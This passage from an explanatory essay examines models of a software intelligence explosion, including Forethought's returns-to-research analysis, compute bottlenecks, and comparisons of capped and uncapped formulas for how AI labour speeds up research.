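Researchers have also tried to calculate whether better software could keep speeding up its own improvement with no additional chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has built an explicit model of this process. The model begins when AI systems can do all of AI research. It holds the computation for experiments constant and assumes that research labour is proportional to software quality, because more efficient AI systems can do more research on the same chips. Better AI therefore provides more research labour, which improves AI further. Hutter found an explosion implausible in very nearly the same situation.

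The result depends mainly on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. A simplified version shows why 1 is the critical value. For each further doubling of software, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile, the doubled software supplies twice the labour. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

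2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the outcomes are very different:

| Returns, r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | over 500 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 5 years |
| 2 | 29 percent less time than the last | 20 months |

An r above 1 corresponds to p above 1 in the growth equation. The value of r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued from empirical evidence that the feedback could outweigh this difficulty.

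Forethought estimates a probability of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate after full automation. It also expects an initial jump to between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Its model limits how efficient software can become, so progress eventually slows and reaches a plateau even in the explosive version. METR's estimate of a doubled pace matches the low end of Forethought's range for the initial jump, but Forethought's model starts from full automation, which has not yet been reached. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

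A probability of 60 percent fairly reflects how little anyone knows about r. Estimating r requires measuring both how much effort went into AI software and how much the software improved, and Epoch AI's doubts about measuring the improvement apply fully here.

### Experiments compete for the same chips

The main objection to such models is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computation. A million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an explosion. Labour must be able to replace computation in research fairly easily, and AI systems must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

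How easily labour can replace computation makes an enormous difference. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that depend on each other. With equal weights and computation fixed at 1, the pace of progress is

(½ + ½ × labour^(−0.2))^(−5)

As labour grows without limit, the second term in the bracket shrinks to nothing and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about thirtyfold and no more. Greenblatt's formula has no such cap:

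| AI labour multiplied by | Pace, Greenblatt's formula | Pace, capped formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 45 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,000 times | 24 times |

At ten times today's labour the two formulas almost agree, so it is hard to tell from present-day data which is right. The 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks estimated the relationship statistically and found, in its baseline version, that labour can replace computation easily enough for an explosion. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate.

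Even under the formula without a cap, acceleration requires a higher r. With computation fixed, doubling labour multiplies effective research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. Each doubling of software then comes sooner than the last only if r is above about 1.8. An r of 1.5 would be enough for acceleration if experiments were unlimited, but with scarce experiments progress would gradually slow.

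Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves that computation, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the critical value of r falls back to 1. This argument applies well to experiments that researchers can run on small models, but poorly to the scale-dependent changes that may explain much of past progress, because a small experiment would miss them.

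In a closed simulation, the agents and their experiments share a fixed amount of computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, the society would progress fastest if it gave 55 percent of that power to thinking and 45 percent to experiments. Once thinking takes more than 55 percent, each additional agent would slow the society's research.
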